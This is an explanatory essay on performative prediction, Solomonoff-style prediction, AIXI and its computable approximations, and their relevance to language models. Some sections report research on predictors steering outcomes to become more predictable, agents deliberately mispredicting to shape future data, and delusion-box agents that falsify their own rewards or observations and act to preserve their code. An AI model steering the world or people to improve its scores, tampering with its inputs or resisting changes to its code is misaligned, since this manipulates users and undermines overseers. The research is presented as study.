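A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When people or machines react to a forecast in this way, the accurate forecast can differ from the one with the lowest loss. The universal predictor's rule isn't designed to find the lowest-loss forecast. An agent rewarded for accuracy gains by finding it and by making later data easier to predict.

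### The assumption that fails

The predictor's bounds assume that one computable distribution μ generates the sequence, whatever the predictor announces. Older work on rewarding human forecasters made a similar assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly rules out any influence of the forecaster on the event.

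If the source reacts, the probability of the next symbol depends on the forecast. No program can compute the universal predictor's forecasts, so a source that reacts to them may be uncomputable too. In that case K(μ) is undefined, so the bounds that use it don't apply. The adversary who always writes the opposite of the guess is an extreme case.

The bounds compare two predictors on the same sequence, but when the sequence reacts to predictions, a different predictor would have produced a different sequence. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) therefore separates two standards. A forecaster can do well in hindsight on the data its own forecasts led to, or do well compared with what other forecasts would have achieved on the data those forecasts would have led to.

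### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define both standards formally. Deploying a model with parameters θ leads to a distribution D(θ) over the data. A model is stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the first one induces. It is optimal if its expected loss on its own data, its performative risk, is the lowest that any model achieves on its own data:

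stable: θ_S minimises the loss of θ on D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises the loss of θ on D(θ).

In the first line, the data stay fixed while θ varies. In the second, they change with θ.

One example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, announcing a probability p of heads makes the true probability q = 0.6 + 0.2p. The loss is the squared distance between p and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A stable forecast equals the true probability it produces, so p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.75.

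To find the optimal forecast, we can split the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first part is the coin's noise, and the second is the forecast's error. Substituting for q gives 0.6 − p + 0.6p², which is lowest at p = 5/6.

| Forecast | True probability | Noise | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

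The optimal forecast overstates the probability of heads by almost 7 percentage points. It still has the lower loss because it makes the coin's outcome more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

In this example, repeated retraining approaches the stable forecast. A first forecast of 0.5 makes the true probability 0.7. A model fitted to those tosses forecasts 0.7, which makes the true probability 0.74, and the next rounds give 0.748 and 0.7496. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

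A stable forecast can still be a bad one. If an event always occurred with exactly the probability announced for it, every forecast would be stable, but a forecast of 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 would have none. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

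Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once people react to it. In a simplified example by Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing keeps cases low, so any forecast above one half is followed by few cases, and any other forecast is followed by many. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous. Their result doesn't apply here because the reaction jumps at one half.

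*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently achieve calibration (forecasts that match outcomes on average), even when a small change in the forecast causes an abrupt change in how people react. In the Covid example, the forecaster could announce 50 per cent half the time and 51 per cent the other half. Case numbers are then high after half of the announcements, which matches the average forecast almost exactly, although each forecast is about as wrong as a coin toss. The paper also proves that calibrated forecasts can have the highest possible performative risk, so calibration alone is a weak reason to choose a forecaster.

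Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome for each possible response instead. A forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. However, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that conditional forecasts give a predictor a new way to influence which action people take, by misreporting some of the forecasts.

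### Where the universal predictor settles

Solomonoff's theorem no longer applies to the coin if the universal predictor supplies the forecasts, but dominance still holds and is enough to work out what happens.

Let bₖ be the (rescaled) universal probability of heads that the predictor announces before toss k. The true probability is then 0.6 + 0.2bₖ. Compare the predictor with a simple rival, ν, that always announces 0.75. By dominance, the rival's total logarithmic loss on the same tosses can be lower by at most K(ν) ln 2, plus a constant. But the true probability is always four times as far from bₖ as it is from 0.75, so the rival gains on average at every toss where the two differ. Standard inequalities between relative entropy and squared differences put the expected gain at 1.06 × (bₖ − 0.75)² or more. Adding up the gains gives

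Σₖ E[(bₖ − 0.75)²] ≤ 0.95 · K(ν) ln 2 + O(1).

The sum is finite, so the forecasts approach 0.75. The universal predictor reaches this stable forecast without separate rounds of retraining because it updates its probabilities after each toss. It doesn't move on to 0.833 because that would be a worse forecast than 0.75 for the tosses it sees, and its rule doesn't take into account the tosses it would have seen after announcing 0.833.

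### An agent rewarded for accuracy

AIXI's prior can describe the reacting coin unchanged if the forecast is treated as one of the agent's outputs. Suppose the agent announces a probability in steps of 0.01 and receives a reward of 1 minus the squared error. The informed agent announces 0.83, the allowed value closest to the optimum. It does so even with a horizon of one, because the forecast affects the same toss that determines its reward. AIXI may never settle on 0.83, because it may never try that forecast and learn how the coin responds.

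If the forecast affects later data, the horizon matters as well. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of this in which a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers have an average of zero, and the learner's loss is the squared error. If its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next step.

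Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1, so that predicting zero for both gives an expected loss of 2 per step. Raising the second prediction to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected loss but removes 1 from the next step's, so doing this in every step gives a loss of about 1.25. An agent with a horizon of one predicts zero, but an informed agent that counts at least one later step deliberately predicts wrongly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same incentive on a larger scale, where an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable.

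### Agents that can alter their own inputs

The easiest data to predict are data that the agent writes itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents modelled on AIXI that have access to a "delusion box", a device that can change observations before they reach the agent. Part of each action is a program for the box. They compare four agents, which differ in what they maximise:

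| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Produces observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of inputs predicted correctly | Replaces its inputs with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Number and weight of explanations ruled out | Avoids using it consistently |

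Let P be the probability that AIXI, a reinforcement-learning agent, gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 per step when there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 0.5.

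The prediction-seeking agent can use Solomonoff induction for its guesses and a formula like AIXI's for its actions. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that some box exists than learning the whole environment in detail. Once it has learned this, it uses the box to feed itself a simple sequence, which it predicts perfectly. A plain universal predictor would make the same guesses from the same inputs. The agent differs only in having the second formula, which chooses actions to make its future guesses correct.

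A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a sequence it programmed itself, because the sequence doesn't rule out any more explanations of the outside world. The agent does best by continuing to observe that world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to preserve its code, because the box supplies full reward for as long as the code survives. The reinforcement-learning agent can still watch for threats, since it only has to falsify its reward. The prediction-seeking agent has to falsify everything it observes, so it must either lose sight of threats or accept prediction errors. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, though it too would try to protect its code.

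They call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The arguments assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists, and AIXI may never explore that much. For the knowledge-seeking agent, the statement covers only the version that already knows its environment.

### Scoring rules when forecasts matter

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast based on the outcome. It is strictly proper if forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, assuming that the forecast can't affect the outcome. Squared and logarithmic loss are both strictly proper.

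Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction under which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best score. They also bound the error of the best-scoring forecast. For squared loss and two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from one half. In the coin example, this bound is 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067, which equals the best-scoring forecast's error.

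With two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as one likes. But the stakes must then vary enormously, perhaps from millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds to a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this result by scoring only the error and not the noise. In the coin example, the stable forecast would then have a loss of 0 and the optimal one a loss of 0.0044. Nobody observes q directly, but if the coin lands twice independently after the same forecast, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (q − p)² on average. A second outcome is hard to get, since an election or a bank run happens only once.

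Other proposals change the setting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits. *Joint Scoring Rules* makes predictors compete for scores that sum to zero, so they can't all gain from an outcome that is easier to predict.

Scoring that rewards honest forecasts still leaves a choice if several forecasts would be accurate. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and if it forecasts 10, 60 or 90 per cent, the run will have that probability. The expected squared losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent score equally well, even though the bank is probably safe after the first and will probably fail after the second. Retraining moves any forecast that starts below 60 per cent to 10 per cent, and any that starts above 60 to 90.

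Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this choice as a form of agency and proposes to remove it by having the predictor report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that result when readers act on any part of the set, or on no answer. In Heitzig's example, a start-up's chance of success is 40 per cent if the founder gets no answer, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be self-fulfilling. The reported set covers 10 to about 26 per cent, plus scattered values up to 40. A variant that must include all three self-fulfilling forecasts covers 10 to 90 per cent, which gives the founder very little information.

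An older proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this tells the reader about a world other than the real one. But his own rule requires knowing the reaction to every possible answer, and we can observe the outcome only for the answer that is announced.

### Could a trained predictor learn to steer?

The universal predictor doesn't choose its predictions for their effect on what happens, because its definition contains no term for that effect. A trained predictor has no such definition, and its behaviour depends on which versions the training process keeps.

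Krueger and colleagues tried several training methods on their test with two random numbers. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its loss on the current data, almost always produced honest predictions. Population-based training often didn't, especially with large populations. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that has made its own data easier to predict has a low loss, so the method copies it, even though each learner's own training only reduces its loss on the current step.

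Training can also produce steering when it doesn't select for long-term results. In a second test, a learner that should value only its immediate reward played a repeated game against its own previous move. In three of five runs with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the learner kept making the move that helps its future self. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so the estimates credited the current move with rewards that the previous move had earned.

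Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's steering benefits another, greatly reduced the problem in both tests. The same method didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed the users' interests more.

People can produce a similar effect even when the model doesn't steer them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with 201 participants in which an AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over five rounds. The AI's way of predicting stayed the same, but the participants adapted to its predictions. A developer who kept whichever model was most accurate in use could therefore accidentally select for models that influence people.

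*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to forbid that kind of selection. In this design, the predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and developers never choose between versions of the predictor based on the errors those versions make after deployment. Observed outcomes may enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary data.

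*Joint Scoring Rules* raises a possibility that this condition alone doesn't exclude. A model trained only on historical data might learn to pursue accuracy in general, then use any influence it gains to increase its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful steering would take many coordinated errors, which few possible predictors make and which training doesn't reward. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but haven't measured either in a trained system.

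## What remains of the difference when both are approximated and run?

No program can compute the universal predictor or AIXI exactly, so real systems only approximate them. In theory, the two are about equally hard to approximate, as long as the agent may take actions slightly worse than AIXI's. In practice, the best-known agent modeled on AIXI contains a predictor and runs it hundreds of times to choose a single action. Several newer designs avoid most of that computation by predicting the agent's own actions or rewards.

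### Computable in the limit

A function is computable in the limit if some program produces, for each input, a series of answers that settles on the right one. For example, a program can test whether another program halts by running it and outputting "no" until it halts, then "yes". The answer changes at most once and ends up right, but while it is "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should be at least computable in the limit, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it and it can't guide practical work.

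The universal prior of a string passes this test. It can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ has finished writing the string, and this total only rises. The probability of the next symbol is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can go up and down before it settles. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program approaches these probabilities steadily from one side. It also shows that if the prior leaves out programs whose output ends after finitely many symbols, then on some universal machines it isn't even computable in the limit, because computing it would require knowing which programs never stop writing.

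The first of two difficulties that AIXI adds is a tie between actions. If two actions have exactly the same value, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing, so an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on either. Even the informed agent has this problem, as does the universal predictor when it has to guess a symbol instead of stating a probability.

The second difficulty arises when the agent discounts rewards over an unlimited future. Hutter's 2005 definition of value then counts only futures in which the environment produces inputs forever, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never stop. Leike and Hutter avoid this by adding the rewards step by step, so rewards received before the environment stops also count.

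To deal with ties, the agent may choose any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. It can then keep its current choice until another action leads by a clear margin. Once the estimates have settled, no action gains such a lead again, so the choice settles too.

| What one wants to know | What an ordinary program can provide |
|---|---|
| Universal prior of a string | Estimates that rise towards it |
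| Universal probability of the next symbol | Estimates that settle on it |
| Nearly optimal action of the informed agent | The answer itself |
| Exact action of the informed agent | Estimates that settle on it |
| Nearly optimal action of AIXI | Estimates that settle on it |
| Exact action of AIXI | No known method without a device that decides which programs halt |

For the last row, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI isn't computable in the limit under the older definition with discounting, on a particular universal machine. Their results don't settle whether AIXI is computable in the limit with a fixed lifetime or under their own definition.

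None of these procedures comes with a bound on its remaining error. Any predictor that can be run also gets every guess wrong on some computable sequence, which one can produce by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each guess. The program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor's own, so the universal predictor would make at most about as many mistakes on the sequence as the program has bits.

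### Running every short program

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable agent that searches among all programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a complete policy that outputs, in every cycle, an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Since a program could be selected because its estimate is too high, AIXItl first searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overestimates its reward, and considers only programs with such a proof.

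Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by AIXI's own expected reward, as any program within the limits that has a proof of this kind. AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle, plus the initial search for proofs. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, one action takes about 10^33 steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40 million years.

A predictor that ran every program of up to 100 bits for 1,000 steps would take about as long as AIXItl with the same limits. The factor 2^l comes from not knowing which short program is right, a problem both ideals share. Planning adds no separate term to AIXItl's running time because each candidate has to do its own planning within its t steps.

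### The cost of looking ahead

An agent that searches one model of the world for the best action needs more computation than a predictor with the same model. AIXI's formula covers every combination of future actions and inputs. With two possible actions and two possible inputs, each step multiplies the number of branches by four, so a ten-step search has 4^10 = 1,048,576 branches and a twenty-step search about 1.1 trillion. The predictor evaluates its mixture once for each symbol.

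If the model contains only passive environments, all of this searching is wasted on a prediction task, because a one-step comparison gives the same guess. Prediction is easy to plan for because the agent's guesses change neither the world nor what the agent learns. Planning can still be hard when only the first of these holds. Leike and Hutter cite a result on planning with a hidden state, which concerns the problem of deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time. It remains that hard even if the actions never change the hidden state.

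### A small mixture that runs

Context-tree weighting, published by Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens in 1995, is the same type of predictor as Solomonoff's but uses a much smaller class of explanations. It considers all rules that predict the next bit from at most D preceding bits, rather than all programs.

Each rule is a tree. A tree with one branching looks only at the last bit and keeps separate counts for what followed a 0 and what followed a 1. Larger trees look further back, and they may do so only in some cases, for example only if the last bit was a 1. If a 0 bits and b 1 bits have followed a given context, the rule estimates the probability of another 1 as

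(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

After five cases in which a 1 followed a 0, this gives 5.5/6, or about 92 per cent.

As in the universal prior, simpler rules get more weight. A tree's code has a 1 for each branching and a 0 for each end point above the maximum depth D, and a tree with a Γ-bit code gets weight 2^(−Γ). The tree with one branching has the code 100, so its weight is 1/8 for any D above 1.

There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. The algorithm doesn't handle them one by one. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the formula that computes the whole mixture from a single tree of counts:

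P(node) = ½ · (probability from the node's own counts) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch).

The first term covers all rules that stop at this node, and the second covers all rules that branch there. At the maximum depth D, the node's probability depends only on its own counts. A new bit affects only the nodes on the current context's path, which has six nodes if D is 5.

The halving argument from the universal predictor works here too. On 010101…, the tree with one branching gives the first million symbols a probability of about 1 in 1.6 million. The mixture therefore gives them a probability of at least 1 in 12.6 million, or 2^(−23.6), so guessing the more likely symbol each time leads to at most 23 mistakes, not counting the first few bits, which serve as context.

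But the guarantee covers only patterns in which each bit depends on the previous D bits. Suppose a sequence has a 1 at every square-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else. A short program computes it, so the universal predictor makes only a few mistakes. For context-tree weighting with D = 32, the previous 32 bits are eventually all zeros before each 1, so it can't learn when the next 1 is due, however many examples it gets. It misses nearly all of the 1,000 squares in the first million positions.

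### From predictor to agent

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that uses this predictor, and called it the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The agent encodes all actions, observations and rewards as bits. It adds each action's bits to the history as context for later predictions but doesn't update its counts on them. Like AIXI's prior, its model therefore assigns probabilities to observations and rewards but not to actions.

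Veness and colleagues adapt the convergence theorem to any such mixture. For every model in the class, the total squared error over a given series of actions is at most ln(1/w) plus the relative entropy between the true environment and the model, where w is the model's weight. So if the predictions stay bad, the class contains no good model. As with AIXI, the theorem doesn't cover actions the agent never tries.

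The second part of the agent is a tree search that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. One simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the present, the search follows actions and inputs that earlier simulations have already covered.
2. When it reaches a new situation, it adds that situation to the tree.
3. From there it picks random actions and draws inputs from the model until it reaches the horizon.
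4. It uses the total reward to update the average for every situation along the path.

In the first stage, the search has to divide its time between actions that look good and actions it has rarely tried. It therefore scores each action by adding a bonus of C√(ln T/Tₐ) to the action's estimated value, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and picks the action with the highest score. T is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the situation, Tₐ is how many of those tried the action, and C is a constant. If T is 100, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.07C, while one tried 50 times gets 0.30C.

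As the number of simulations increases, the estimates converge to the values from a full search. The model also updates on the simulated inputs within each simulation, so an action's estimated value can include the benefit of the information it provides.

### Biased rock-paper-scissors

Biased rock-paper-scissors is the closest to prediction of the games used to test MC-AIXI-CTW. The opponent plays rock again if it has just won a round with rock, and otherwise picks a move uniformly at random. The agent has to predict the opponent's next move and beat it.

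Suppose a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent that has learned the rule and considers only the next round plays paper whenever the opponent is certain to play rock, and wins. In all other rounds, every move has an expected reward of 0. If the agent chooses at random in those rounds, the opponent wins with rock in one ninth of them. One round in ten is therefore a certain win for the agent, and its average reward is 0.1.

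Looking two rounds ahead improves this. The agent should always play scissors in an uncertain round. Its expected reward for that round is still 0, but the opponent now wins with rock one time in three, and after each such loss the agent is certain to win the next round. A quarter of all rounds are then certain wins, which raises the average reward to 0.25, the best possible.

The predictor has the same information about the opponent in both cases. The planning agent earns more because its actions make the opponent predictable more often, so the game is not quite passive, though it looks like a prediction task.

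*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, repeats this test with the agent's default settings. For each move, MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations with a horizon of four rounds, so it sampled up to 800 simulated inputs from its predictor. Kim and Lee note that the agent can reach optimal performance, as Veness and colleagues had reported, but with orders of magnitude more computation than their own test allowed. The other games in their comparison, a poker game with three cards and a walk on a 4 × 4 grid, are just as small. Veness and colleagues also ran the agent on a much larger task, a version of Pacman in which it sees only part of the maze.

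The built agent also needed to explore by acting at random, which AIXI's formula doesn't include. In Kim and Lee's settings, nearly all of its actions are random at first, and the share gradually falls. Without this exploration, it might never see the results of some actions.

### Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

Another way to approximate the predictor is to train a neural network. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues trained networks, including transformers, to predict the output of randomly generated programs run on a universal machine.

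This works in principle because, when sequences come from a mixture of sources, the mixture's own predictions have the lowest average logarithmic loss. When the sources are random programs with a time limit, the mixture is a time-limited version of the universal prior. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore make the same predictions as that time-limited prior, without listing the programs. In the experiments, larger networks did better, and training on program outputs also helped on other kinds of sequences.

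There is no equally direct method for AIXI. One can prepare a predictor's training sequences in advance because its guesses don't affect them, but an agent's actions affect the data it receives. And the correct action to train the agent on would be AIXI's, which nobody can compute.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI values each action by the reward that follows if every later action is the best one, so it needs a search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which values an action by the reward that follows if the agent then behaves as it predicts it will. Self-AIXI uses a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies, the second of which learns from the agent's own past actions. The agent takes the action with the highest value under the two mixtures together, so it maximises only once per step.

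The agent improves because its choice is always at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. The chosen action then becomes part of the history, and the policy mixture learns to predict such choices, so the agent computes later values using a better policy. Catt and colleagues compare this to programs such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves found by a search.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both measured under the universal prior, tends to zero under two conditions. The policy mixture must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. Also, Self-AIXI's average shortfall in value after the worst of the actions it rarely takes must be at most slightly larger than after the actions it chooses. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must be less than about 11 per cent larger. Catt and colleagues expect the second condition to hold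 except in exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

Kim and Lee call these assumptions unjustified and credit the criticism to Cole Wyeth. They repair the proof by making the agent occasionally take a random action, which removes the need for the condition about neglected actions. If exploration is rare enough, the agent's shortfall compared with the best possible policy eventually stays below any chosen ε.

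Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation that used context-tree weighting to predict and tree search to estimate values. It did better than an AIXI approximation in three environments and equally well in two others. This supports the idea on small tasks, though the tested version still relied on search.

### Predicting one's own reward

Kim and Lee remove the model of the environment too. Their agent, AIQI, predicts each possible action's return, the discounted reward over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, occasionally takes a random one, and does no planning.

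For example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the three-step return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. AIQI rounds this down to a value on a fixed scale, perhaps 0.6, and treats the result as a symbol in a sequence. A Bayesian mixture then predicts that symbol from the history and the action.

The agent learns an action's return only H steps after taking it. AIQI therefore inserts a return into the history only every N steps, where N is at least H, and uses N separate predictors so that one is ready at every step.

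Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible policy's value. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions require a random action in at most one step in 1,000, a scale with at least 1,000 levels, a return over 66 steps and 104 separate predictors.

The theorem also requires the predictors' class to contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This is hard to guarantee because those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which in turn depend on its predictors. The reflective oracles described earlier are one solution.

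On a prediction task with H = 1, AIQI compares the chance of a reward for each guess, as AIXI does with a horizon of one. Its random actions protect it from some of the long losing runs that such an agent could have. In the example with a million rival environments, an agent that guessed at random in one step out of 1,000 would try the rewarded guess after about 2,000 steps on average. But it would also forever make about one unnecessary mistake per 2,000 guesses, even on a sequence without noise, where the universal predictor eventually makes none.

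AIQI has a weakness that AIXI avoids when both learn from another agent's behaviour. Suppose a reward of 1 comes only after a series of correct actions, and a safe first action leads to a reward of 0.3. If the other agent completes the series only 15 per cent of the times it starts, the average return for starting is 0.15. AIQI learns this average and prefers the safe action. AIXI learns how the environment responds and can work out that completing the series is better. Kim and Lee use an example of this form to prove that AIQI can fail where a good policy exists.

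They also tested a version of AIQI based on context-tree weighting. In rock-paper-scissors, it calculates the probabilities of nine possible returns for each of three moves instead of simulating 200 futures. It did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in all three games when computing time was limited. The test doesn't show which agent learns more from each round, because AIQI's runs lasted 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW's 10,000, and in rock-paper-scissors MC-AIXI-CTW also reduced its share of random moves ten times more slowly.

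### Predicting actions and inputs together

Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that uses a single prior to assign probabilities to both its actions and its inputs. Each explanation in this prior is a whole universe, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent learns from both, then uses its predictions either to plan or to learn a policy. Hutter had mentioned a prior of this type as the one alternative to AIXI's that he hadn't ruled out.

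Under such a prior, an action can be evidence about something it doesn't cause. For example, if an exact copy of the agent writes the hidden sequence in a prediction task, the copy has probably written whichever symbol the agent guesses. Guessing 0 and guessing 1 then each have a high probability of being right, although neither guess changes the sequence. The universal predictor can't give both symbols a high probability.

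Meulemans and colleagues focus mainly on situations with several agents. In their example, two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice cooperates. Under AIXI's prior, the agent's outputs don't count as evidence in this way.

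The agent's predictions provably converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is in its class. Groups of such agents also approach an equilibrium in which each acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs. The universal version uses reflective oracles to include universes that contain other agents of the same kind, so it can't run as defined. The work consists of definitions and proofs, so it has no scores to compare with those of MC-AIXI-CTW or AIQI.

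### Language models

According to Meulemans and colleagues, the main approach to building agents from language models is to train a network to predict text and then adjust it with model-free reinforcement learning.

During the first stage, the model's situation is quite close to the universal predictor's. Its predictions don't affect the training text, and it receives each correct symbol after predicting it. Training also reduces logarithmic loss, the measure used in the bounds for the universal prior. But those bounds depend on dominance, and a trained network can't dominate every computable source. The network is itself a program, so there is a computable sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. How it weights explanations depends on its architecture and training text, so the link with program length is at best an analogy.

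The difference in feedback between the two ideals carries over to the second stage. Suppose a model writes an answer of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and receives a single reward of 0 or 1. That reward provides at most one bit of information. A correct answer of the same length would show the model 1,000 tokens, each of which could provide up to 15.6 bits if there are 50,000 possible tokens. This calculation applies to any learner.

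A model that started by producing random tokens would almost never receive a reward, so it would have practically no chance of learning long answers from such rewards alone. The first stage makes good answers likely enough for the rewards to be useful. This loosely resembles the case of labelled examples, where AIXI could learn most of the task from observations and needed rewards only for the rest. But AIXI uses one prior and one update rule throughout, while the second stage changes the network by a different rule from the first, and AIXI's theory gives no bound on how many rewards the second stage needs.

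The comparison with AIXI is weakest for planning. AIXI uses its predictions to work out the consequences of each action. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the second stage of training usually uses the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy, then improves the policy using past results. AIQI is a closer match because it also learns from returns without a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on a Bayesian mixture that a trained network doesn't have.

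Like the embedded agent, and unlike AIXI, language models also assign probabilities to their own outputs. Meulemans and colleagues therefore consider their agent a useful theoretical model of current systems. Whether a system assigns these probabilities matters when it continues a text that already contains its own guesses.

Suppose a hidden sequence is either all 0s or all 1s, with equal probability, and a predictor was trained on transcripts by people who knew the sequence and named the right symbol 90 per cent of the time. If the predictor writes a 1 and treats it like any other text, it raises its probability that the sequence is all 1s from 50 to 90 per cent, although it has learned nothing about the sequence. If it writes a second 1, still without feedback, the probability rises to almost 99 per cent. AIXI's action-conditional prior would leave the probability at 50 per cent.
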